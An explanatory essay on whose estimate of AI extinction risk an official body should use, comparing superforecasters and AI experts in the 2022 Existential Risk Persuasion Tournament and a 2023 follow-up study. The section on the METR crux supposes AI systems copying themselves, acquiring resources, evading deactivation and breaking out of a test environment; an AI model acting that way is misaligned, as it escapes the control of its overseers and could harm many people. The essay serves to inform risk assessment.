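# Superforecasters or domain experts: whose estimate of AI extinction risk should an official body use?

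## The two groups and the official choice between them

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence wipes out humanity, or nearly does, by a stated date. Because this has never happened, nobody can estimate the chance from past frequencies, as an insurer does for house fires. Published figures therefore rest on human judgement. Researchers collect probability estimates from people who have thought about the matter.

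If an international scientific panel or a government office preparing a national risk assessment wants an estimate of AI extinction risk, it will soon find the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, reports that the median (middle) forecast of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3%, about eight times as high, among the AI experts.

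The office has reasonable grounds to trust both groups. Superforecasters have a record of scored predictions, though on other subjects. The experts know this subject, but nobody chose them for their forecasting accuracy.

### Superforecasters

The idea of the superforecaster grew out of a disappointing result about experts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, asked professionals to put probabilities on political events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) write in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the professionals often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, or even chance. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review of this research, that "hedgehogs", who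 apply one big idea to everything, scored lowest, while "foxes", who combine many small ideas and doubt their own ability to predict, scored highest.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) defines these as competitions on equal terms that show who gives more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. Five university teams took part. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet and won by a wide margin. At the end of each year, the project named its most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them together in elite teams.

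If the top 2% of forecasters had only been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average the following year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that these superforecasters instead stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. Kokotajlo's review is a little less favourable, since it found that about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. Chance alone would have kept hardly any of them there, so the skill is real, at least on the questions IARPA asked.

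In the first two years there were 199 of those questions, which stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and another asked whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. According to Kokotajlo, the questions were also deliberately chosen so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The question of AI extinction by 2100 is different because 2100 was 78 years away at the time of the XPT, such an extinction had no precedent, and both groups put its probability far below 10%.

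When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the tournament's results, it credited superforecasters with a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. This does not mean that superforecasters are bad at long-range questions. Kokotajlo argues that their habits look like general truth-finding skills, because people who did well on one sort of geopolitical question tended to do well on the others. Success across varied subjects is fair evidence of general skill, but weaker evidence that the skill extends from questions about the coming months to questions about the coming decades, which nobody has yet been able to test.

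The claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 30% comes from a study that had no superforecaster-only group, according to technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. In that study, the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts, applied to a pool made up mostly of ordinary volunteers, outperformed the analysts' internal prediction market, and part of the advantage came from the formula. The same review found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and in the best one the forecasters and a group of health professionals performed about equally. The record therefore shows that superforecasters predict better than other volunteers, but it provides much less evidence on whether they predict better than people who know the field.

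### Domain experts

A domain expert here is a participant the organisers chose for their knowledge of the risk in question. The XPT had experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that draws on the tournament, describes them as typically working on these issues in academic departments, research labs or think tanks.

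For nuclear weapons or climate, it is fairly clear what a domain expert knows. "AI expert" is a looser term. It can mean a machine-learning researcher, who builds and trains the systems and has a sense of what next year's models will be able to do; a safety researcher, who studies how an AI system might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend and how to prevent that; or a policy analyst, who studies how firms, armies and governments respond to new technology. Hardly anyone is expert in all three fields, but an estimate of extinction risk from AI draws on all of them, because it depends on how capable the systems become, whether anyone can control them, and whether people would hand them power or fight back in time.

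*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps the safety literature contains good arguments, and people who learn them become worried, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to read it. The survey does not establish which explanation is right, but under either one, a panel of machine-learning researchers will tend to give a lower estimate than a panel of safety researchers, even though both could accurately be called panels of AI experts.

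Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT as a superforecaster, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His impression was that the organisers had picked experts for having some respectable publication related to one of the risks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his remarks at length. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so this is weak evidence about the group as a whole. But only 29 AI experts gave a forecast on extinction by 2100, so a somewhat different selection of experts could have changed the median.

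### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Three outcomes turn up in this literature under similar names, and figures for one of them regularly stand in for another.

In the XPT, *AI extinction* means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a nuclear war would probably not meet this condition, since people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive.

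*AI catastrophe* means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. With a population of eight billion, that is more than 800 million people. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would count, because the deaths from the Mongol conquests and the Black Death were spread over decades.

*Existential catastrophe* is a broader term than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a world in which people survive but have no say over their future. Other studies define the term differently.

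An official who confuses catastrophe with extinction could misjudge which risk is greater. The superforecasters' median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the loss of a tenth of humanity, were 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. For extinction by 2100, their medians were 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI, making AI about five times as likely to be the cause. These estimates are consistent because the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but would very probably leave survivors.

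Confusing extinction with existential catastrophe causes even larger errors. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' because it covers a broader outcome and a later date, 2120. In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned side, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The 20% does not mean that experts had raised their estimate from 3%, because FRI was asking different people a different question. The sceptics' figure also reflects a difference in participants. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and so cannot be less likely, yet their 0.12% is lower than the 0.38% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for extinction, so the gap must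 come from who took part. A figure is almost useless to an official without its outcome, date and group.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast in time

Forecasting researchers judge forecasters partly by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events to which she gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone shows little skill, because someone who always gives the long-run average will also be calibrated without knowing which events will happen.

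The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Our forecaster scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08 for each of the eight events that happened and (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28 for each of the two that did not. Her average over the ten is 0.32, close to the average of 0.30 in the IARPA tournament. Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes.

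All of this depends on questions whose answers become known. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that the IARPA questions typically resolved within 12 months, which is what allowed the agency to check the forecasts. Feedback also seems to make people better forecasters. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters, who learn quickly and often whether they were right, as an example of unusually good calibration.

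Extinction forecasts cannot get this kind of feedback. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If it does not, they can be scored in 2100, but that is long after the office needed the answer, and the result will settle almost nothing. A forecaster who said 3% would then score 0.0018 and one who said 0.38% would score 0.00003, both excellent scores. Survival has a probability of 97% on the experts' figure and 99.62% on the superforecasters', so observing it should shift the odds between the two by less than 3%. It would take many such cases to separate them. With a hundred independent planets like ours, the chance that all of them survive would be only about 5% on the experts' figure, against 68% on the superforecasters'.

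The remaining evidence is indirect. FRI has scored 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress on these questions, superforecasters especially. The results don't show whether people who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over eighty, and a remark quoted by Big Think estimates that it will be 10 to 20 years before anyone can begin to answer that.

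### Four things the office might do

The office can adopt one group's figure, pool the two, report both, or give no figure.

An official body that adopts a group's estimate defers to that group. It accepts the probability because of who holds it, without judging the arguments. This suits officials who know little about AI, but they still need reasons for choosing which group to defer to.

Pooling means combining the figures by a fixed rule, and the choice of rule can change the result considerably. The plain average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. The Good Judgment Project had more success averaging log odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. This method gives about 1.07%. The project then raised the pooled odds to a power, estimated from data, to correct for the group knowing more than its average forecast suggested. With an illustrative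 power of 1.5, the result falls to about 0.11%, lower than either group's figure. The researchers could fit the power to known outcomes for geopolitical questions, but there are no such outcomes for extinction. The office could also take the median of all the individual forecasts, but 88 of the 117 people who answered were superforecasters, so they would largely determine the result.

If the office reports both figures, it doesn't have to combine them, but it leaves its readers to resolve the disagreement. It has to explain who the groups are, or readers will see only a range from 0.38% to 3% and may take the middle as the answer.

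A body that gives no figure will usually describe the risk in words, which can mislead. Mellers and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took this to mean much better odds. Since 2015 American intelligence analysts have been able to use a seven-point scale as a compromise, with each phrase standing for a range of probabilities. Its lowest label is "Remote", which an analyst would probably use for both 0.38% and 3%.

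## The 2022 tournament and its results

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accuracy, so it has no good way to reward answers to a question that runs to 2100. Three months before the XPT began, Tetlock and his colleagues proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that tournaments also score forecasters on how well they predicted other forecasters' judgements, both of the risks and of which explanations were insightful. The XPT used this method, and its organisers also wanted experts and superforecasters to share what they knew, argue, and try to change each other's minds.

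### The participants

Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI and the other 48 worked on nuclear weapons, climate, biology or existential risk in general. Hadshar reverses the overall totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but this must be a slip, because the tables in the same post show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.

The experts' 3% estimate of AI extinction risk comes only from the AI specialists. Experts in other fields, such as nuclear specialists, could also forecast on AI, but FRI excluded their answers from this figure. The superforecasters were not divided by subject, so their median includes every superforecaster who answered, whatever they knew about AI.

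### Four rounds of forecasting

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that participants first put probabilities on the questions alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. Clancy counts 59 questions and FRI counts 172, presumably because many of the 59 covered several dates. Some were about extinction by the end of the century, and others were about things anyone could check within a year or two, such as AI systems' scores on standard tests. The work was slow, and one participant later recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics.

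In the second round, the organisers put participants into separate online teams of superforecasters and of experts. Team members discussed the questions and could then submit new forecasts. They did not have to agree on a team figure, so the forecasts remained individual. This round let each group work out its own position before it met the other.

The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. AI experts could explain their worries to the superforecasters, who could ask why AI would be different from earlier technologies that had failed to live up to predictions. After the debate, everyone could revise their forecasts again.

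In the last round, the merged teams saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions, and each participant could revise their forecasts one last time. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

Participants held their discussions in written comments, which they read and answered in their own time. One participant, who later commented on FRI's announcement, remembered his team as a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalled that the organisers had asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions each and to look at more if they could. Nearly every superforecaster gave a figure for AI extinction, but they may not all have debated it at length.

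Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. According to Hadshar, the arguments on AI were mostly about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time, and whether they would have a plausible way of killing nearly everyone. People who thought the risk was low pointed out that millions live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find and kill them. They also expected humans to defend themselves. People who thought the risk was high listed possible means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might only need to succeed once.

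### What the organisers paid for

The organisers offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how much they took part and how accurate they were. Participants had to be able to give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours.

The organisers promised accuracy prizes for the 2024 and 2030 questions, to be paid after those dates. Answers to the longer-range questions would come too late for accuracy prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

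Participants earned nothing directly for their own estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each participant gave an estimate, then predicted the estimates that superforecasters and experts would give, and was scored on those predictions. Participants therefore had no financial reason to misstate their own views or to refine them.

The accuracy prize for 2030 could do little to reward better estimates of extinction risk, because both groups' figures will earn almost perfect scores if humanity survives, and no prizes can be awarded if it doesn't.

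The payments did buy time and effort. Many published estimates of AI risk come from surveys that people can finish quickly without defending their answers. The XPT's participants had weeks to think, had to write down their reasons, and heard from people who disagreed. Clancy considers the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe the best that anyone could feasibly produce, though he allows that they may be wrong. The same seems true of the AI forecasts, which were carefully considered, but the tournament's design could not test their accuracy.

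The people who ran the tournament have made fairly modest claims about its value. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, FRI's research director, said the aim was to give policy debates a stated starting point. He added that the experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong". Avital Morris, in a post written with FRI, likewise says the tournament is valuable because it shows how specialists and generalists argue about great risks and turn their beliefs into numbers.

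### The forecasts for AI

These are the groups' median forecasts, with the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters' below each pair.

| | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI extinction** | | | | |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| **AI catastrophe** | | | | |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
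| AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was about 8 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high. People often summarise the disagreement as a tenfold difference, which is a reasonable approximation for 2100 but a poor one for 2030. For catastrophe by 2100, the medians in Hadshar's table give a ratio of 5.6, although her own summary puts it at around four.

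The ratio between the groups' estimates falls as the date gets later, while the difference in percentage points grows. For extinction, the groups were about 0.02 points apart for 2030, 1.07 for 2050 and 2.62 for 2100. An official could therefore correctly say that the groups disagree most about the near future, using the ratio, or most about the distant future, using the difference in points.

The 200-fold difference calls for some caution. The superforecasters' 0.0001% is one in a million, and the experts' 0.02% is one in 5,000. Few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart, and a forecaster who thinks something is practically impossible may type one in a million or one in a hundred thousand without a reason for either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Both groups clearly thought extinction by 2030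 very unlikely, and the experts thought it more likely than the superforecasters did, but the exact ratio may depend a good deal on how people write down very small numbers.

A more robust difference is in when the groups thought AI might become dangerous. Subtracting each group's 2050 figure from its 2100 figure gives a rough estimate of the risk it placed in the second half of the century. (It is rough because the median of a group's differences need not equal the difference between its medians.) For the superforecasters, the result is 0.35 of 0.38 percentage points, or about 92% of the extinction risk they saw by 2100. For the AI experts, it is 1.9 of 3 points, or about 63%. The superforecasters' figures imply an average risk of about 0.0015% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.007% a year afterwards, while the experts' figures imply a slight fall, from about 0.054% to 0.038% a year. The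 experts' annual risk is therefore about 36 times the superforecasters' between 2030 and 2050, but only about five times after 2050.

Dividing each group's extinction figure in the table by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to lead to extinction. By 2100, this is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. These percentages are fairly close, so most of the eightfold gap in the extinction figures comes from disagreement about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. By 2050, the percentages are about 4% for the superforecasters and 22% for the experts. Superforecasters who could imagine an AI catastrophe before 2050 seem mostly not to have expected it to cause extinction. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they combine the medians of two separate questions and nobody gave them as answers.

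### AI compared with other risks

In announcing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The comparison looks different when the gaps are measured as ratios. The table compares the AI forecasts for 2100 with others from the tournament. "Experts" means specialists in the risk concerned, except in the rows for any cause, where it means all the experts.

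| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
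| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.62% | 8.14% | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Nuclear experts' estimates of extinction risk from nuclear weapons exceeded the superforecasters' by almost as large a factor as AI experts' estimates did for AI. The gap in percentage points is small for nuclear weapons mainly because both groups thought extinction from that cause unlikely. An official who concluded that AI experts are unusually alarmed about their own subject would have to conclude much the same about nuclear experts.

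The groups' forecasts also differed more for more extreme outcomes. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at about twice the superforecasters' figure, but they put the chance of extinction from any cause at six times theirs. The pathogen forecasts fit this pattern, with a ratio between two and three for an event that kills 1% of humanity, which is much milder than either catastrophe or extinction. Past plagues also offer some guidance on the likelihood of such an event.

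Clancy, who used the forecasts to estimate the dangers of new biological technology, calculated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of biological extinction 140 times the superforecasters'. This gap is much larger than the ratios above, but it isn't directly comparable with them because it depends partly on his own model. The forecasts behind it were also less considered than the others, because participants made them once, without debate, in a survey after the main tournament. FRI kept the questions out of the tournament itself because its funders worried that discussing the worst pandemics might spread dangerous ideas. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the groups were very far apart only on AI.

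FRI found the same pattern among individuals: participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. A participant's AI forecast therefore partly reflected how dangerous they thought the world was in general.

Both groups attributed a large share of extinction risk to AI. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is half of the 6% that experts as a whole gave for extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is a little over a third of their 1% total. The groups differed more on AI's share of catastrophe risk. The superforecasters' 2.13% for AI is less than a quarter of their total for catastrophe, while the experts' 12% is more than half of theirs.

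These shares are approximate, because FRI asked about total risk as a separate question and the parts don't add up to it. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids sum to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. They may have had other causes in mind, or the gap may only be an effect of adding medians. Either way, an official who added up the separate risks would get a lower total than one who used the direct estimate.

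Readers can also mistake the totals for the AI figures. In the same interview, Karger, the research director, at one point gave the tournament's AI extinction forecasts as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, which are the figures for extinction from all causes. An official could easily make the same mistake in a briefing.

### How little the groups moved

FRI reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues write that after four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. To meet at the log-odds average of their estimates of AI extinction by 2100, about 1.07%, the superforecasters would have had to nearly triple their estimate, and the experts would have had to cut theirs by almost two-thirds.

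Those statements matter because the final medians alone don't show how many people changed their estimates. A median can stay the same while many people move in opposite directions. The final medians do show that an eightfold gap remained between the groups.

According to a reader who went through the full results, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out during the four months. That would have left about 72 superforecasters, but the headline median covers 88, so it must include forecasts from people who left before the last exchange. Dropout may explain some of the failure to converge, but it can't explain all of it, since the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either.

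FRI followed up with a few of the participants in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of them still didn't want to revise their forecasts.

### Disagreement within each group

A single median per group can suggest that the superforecasters agreed on 0.38% and the AI experts on 3%. They didn't.

The full results include confidence intervals, which show how precisely the tournament estimated the group's median. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the bottom. The intervals give little information about how far apart the members were, and none about how unsure each member was of her own figure. A group could be split between people who say 0.01% and people who say 10%, with a cluster in the middle, and still have a narrow interval around its median.

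The survey that FRI ran after the tournament gives a better idea of the spread. Of the people who had forecast AI extinction by 2100, 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts replied. Hadshar reports that the median tournament forecasts of those who replied were 0.225% for the superforecasters and 2% for the experts, both lower than the headline figures. Leaving out ten of the 88 superforecasters can move the middle of their ranking by at most five places, yet their median fell by about 40%, so even superforecasters near the middle of the group gave quite different answers. Leaving out eight of the 29 experts moved the middle by at most four places and lowered their median by a third. The ratio between the two medians barely changed, from about 8 to about 9, so it is less sensitive than either median to who is included.

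The two groups' estimates also overlapped. Hadshar gives separate medians for the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The median for the top five AI experts was 0.24%, so at least three AI experts thought extinction less likely than the typical superforecaster did. The median for the top 16 superforecasters was 0.088%, so at least eight of them gave less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Some superforecasters were more worried about AI than most of their group. McCluskey was one of them, and he couldn't persuade the others to look closely at his reasons.

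## Why discussion did not close the gap

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many XPT participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If he was right, an official body might get a single figure by choosing better-informed people and giving them more time.

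FRI tried something close to this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides had to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. FRI considered four explanations of the disagreement: that the two sides misunderstood each other, that their expectations for the years to 2030 differed, that their longer-run expectations differed, and that their broader worldviews differed.

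### Eight weeks on one subject

FRI recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Its search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because FRI chose participants who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general, but the study is better evidence on whether people with such different views change their forecasts.

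The participants had ample opportunity to close the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky beforehand, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with outside experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened on the study's online forum when the discussion turned combative.

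At the start and the end, everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
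| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. After eight weeks, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest among the concerned participants (2.4%).

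Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave much the same reason, that governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely relative to an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Nearly all the change in forecasts came from the concerned side, and outside events probably contributed at least as much to it as the sceptics' arguments did.

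### Whether the two sides understood each other

When the project ended, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and compared how each group described its opponents' arguments with how the opponents described their own. The descriptions matched fairly well. Both groups said the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. Both said the concerned group argued that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make advanced systems reliably do what people want, and that competition makes developers careless.

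The match was not perfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that survival would need many things to go right. FRI's list of what the concerned group thought the sceptics believed also left out the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. With only three arguments each, people had to leave something out, so these omissions are weak evidence of misunderstanding. But they concern the burden of proof and the timing, and both turned out to matter a good deal.

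FRI calls this "moderate evidence" against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged, and that seems about right. Being able to list an opponent's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants were not. The concerned participants also spent far less time on the project than the sceptics did. Still, 80 hours of hearing the experts' arguments raised the superforecasters' median by just 0.02 percentage points, which counts against the view that they would agree with the experts if they heard them out.

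### What the two sides expected by 2030

The two sides may have disagreed about 2100 because they disagreed about the next few years. If so, they should be able to name cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and roughly hour-long forecasts on four.

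For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and a conditional forecast, their probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI calculated the conditional forecast for a no answer from these, since a consistent person's overall forecast must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer.

The question that brought the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, assesses whether such systems could pose catastrophic risks. FRI works through the question's effect on one typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

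Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance of a yes, and would move to 30.5% after a yes or 19.4% after a no. Blake would barely move, to 0.22% after a yes or 0.196% after a no. A yes would therefore widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. FRI combines the pair's probabilities of a yes into a single figure of 22%. At that probability, a no is more likely and the gap should shrink on average.

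FRI puts the expected reduction at 5.35% of the gap, or 1.22 points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about one point. The difference seems to arise because FRI measured the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. On either calculation, the best question that 22 well-informed people could find among more than 30 should remove only about a twentieth of a typical pair's disagreement.

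This result follows partly from arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that would already imply a forecast above 0.1%. People with very low forecasts must therefore expect most news to change them little. FRI also measured the effect of each question separately, and several surprising events together might move people much further.

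The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk at all on learning whether the American economy grew by at least 4% a year on average until 2030, whether AI systems wrote review articles for good journals and apps that reached the top ten, or whether the US government required testing of AI systems before release. An official might well have expected these answers to bring the two sides closer.

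Each group would change its estimate most if people on its own side changed theirs. If, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would go up from about 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named safety researchers had halved their estimates by then, the median concerned participant would come down from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic wouldn't move. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only when something surprising has come to light. This is reasonable, but it means the members of each group are partly relying on one another, so eleven similar forecasts are weaker evidence than eleven independent ones.

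### The crux about dangerous capabilities

The METR question deserves a closer look, because the answer may arrive while an official body is still using the 2022 figures. A yes requires METR, or a project with similar aims, to conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models have all of the following abilities:

- devising effective strategies for replicating themselves without human help;
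- acquiring resources effectively;
- evading deactivation when operating "in the wild".

In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

Reports of AI agents acting on their own need checking against this wording. The question depends on whether an evaluator concludes that a model can copy itself, pay for the computers it needs, and stay ahead of people trying to turn it off. An agent that broke out of a test environment and attacked outside computers would be relevant evidence, especially if it kept running after its developers tried to stop it, but even a very damaging incident would not settle the question. A finding that a model could copy itself would not settle it either if the model lacked one of the other abilities.

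People can disagree about what would count. One sceptic objected that a model might have the abilities in a form so weak that the answer was "Yes, but only barely", and that having them does not imply an intention to harm people. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study pointed to a detailed criterion, apparently for this question, that looked much harder to meet than the others. The reader thought meeting it would be work for a team of engineers if the model was built to run on specialised hardware.

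A clear yes would still leave the two groups' estimates far apart. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.10% to 1%. The median concerned participant's would stay at about 25%, because members of that group disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would be mildly good news, since it would mean that evaluators were catching these abilities in time to act. After a no, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 22.78% and the median sceptic's would stay at 0.10%.

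The sceptics said throughout that they wanted demonstrations instead of theory, and a tenfold rise is a real response to one. But even a disaster would not bring their estimate close to the concerned group's. FRI asked both groups what their estimates would be if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. On the more careful version of this question, the sceptics' median rose to 1.3%. The concerned group's median went up to 37% in the ten-minute version and down to 17% in the hour-long one. The wording may have differed, but a reversal of that size is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single conditional forecast.

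### What they expected in the longer run

The two sides' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years. It asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10 in that time. The median sceptic said 30%, and the median concerned participant said 40%.

These figures are not forecasts of extinction, and an official should not quote them as such. FRI changed both the period and the outcome, so the near agreement could come from either. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. The gap was still 32-fold with a less extreme outcome and the same deadline, which suggests that the longer period accounts for much of the near agreement. But low well-being is a milder outcome still, so the change in outcome may also have contributed.

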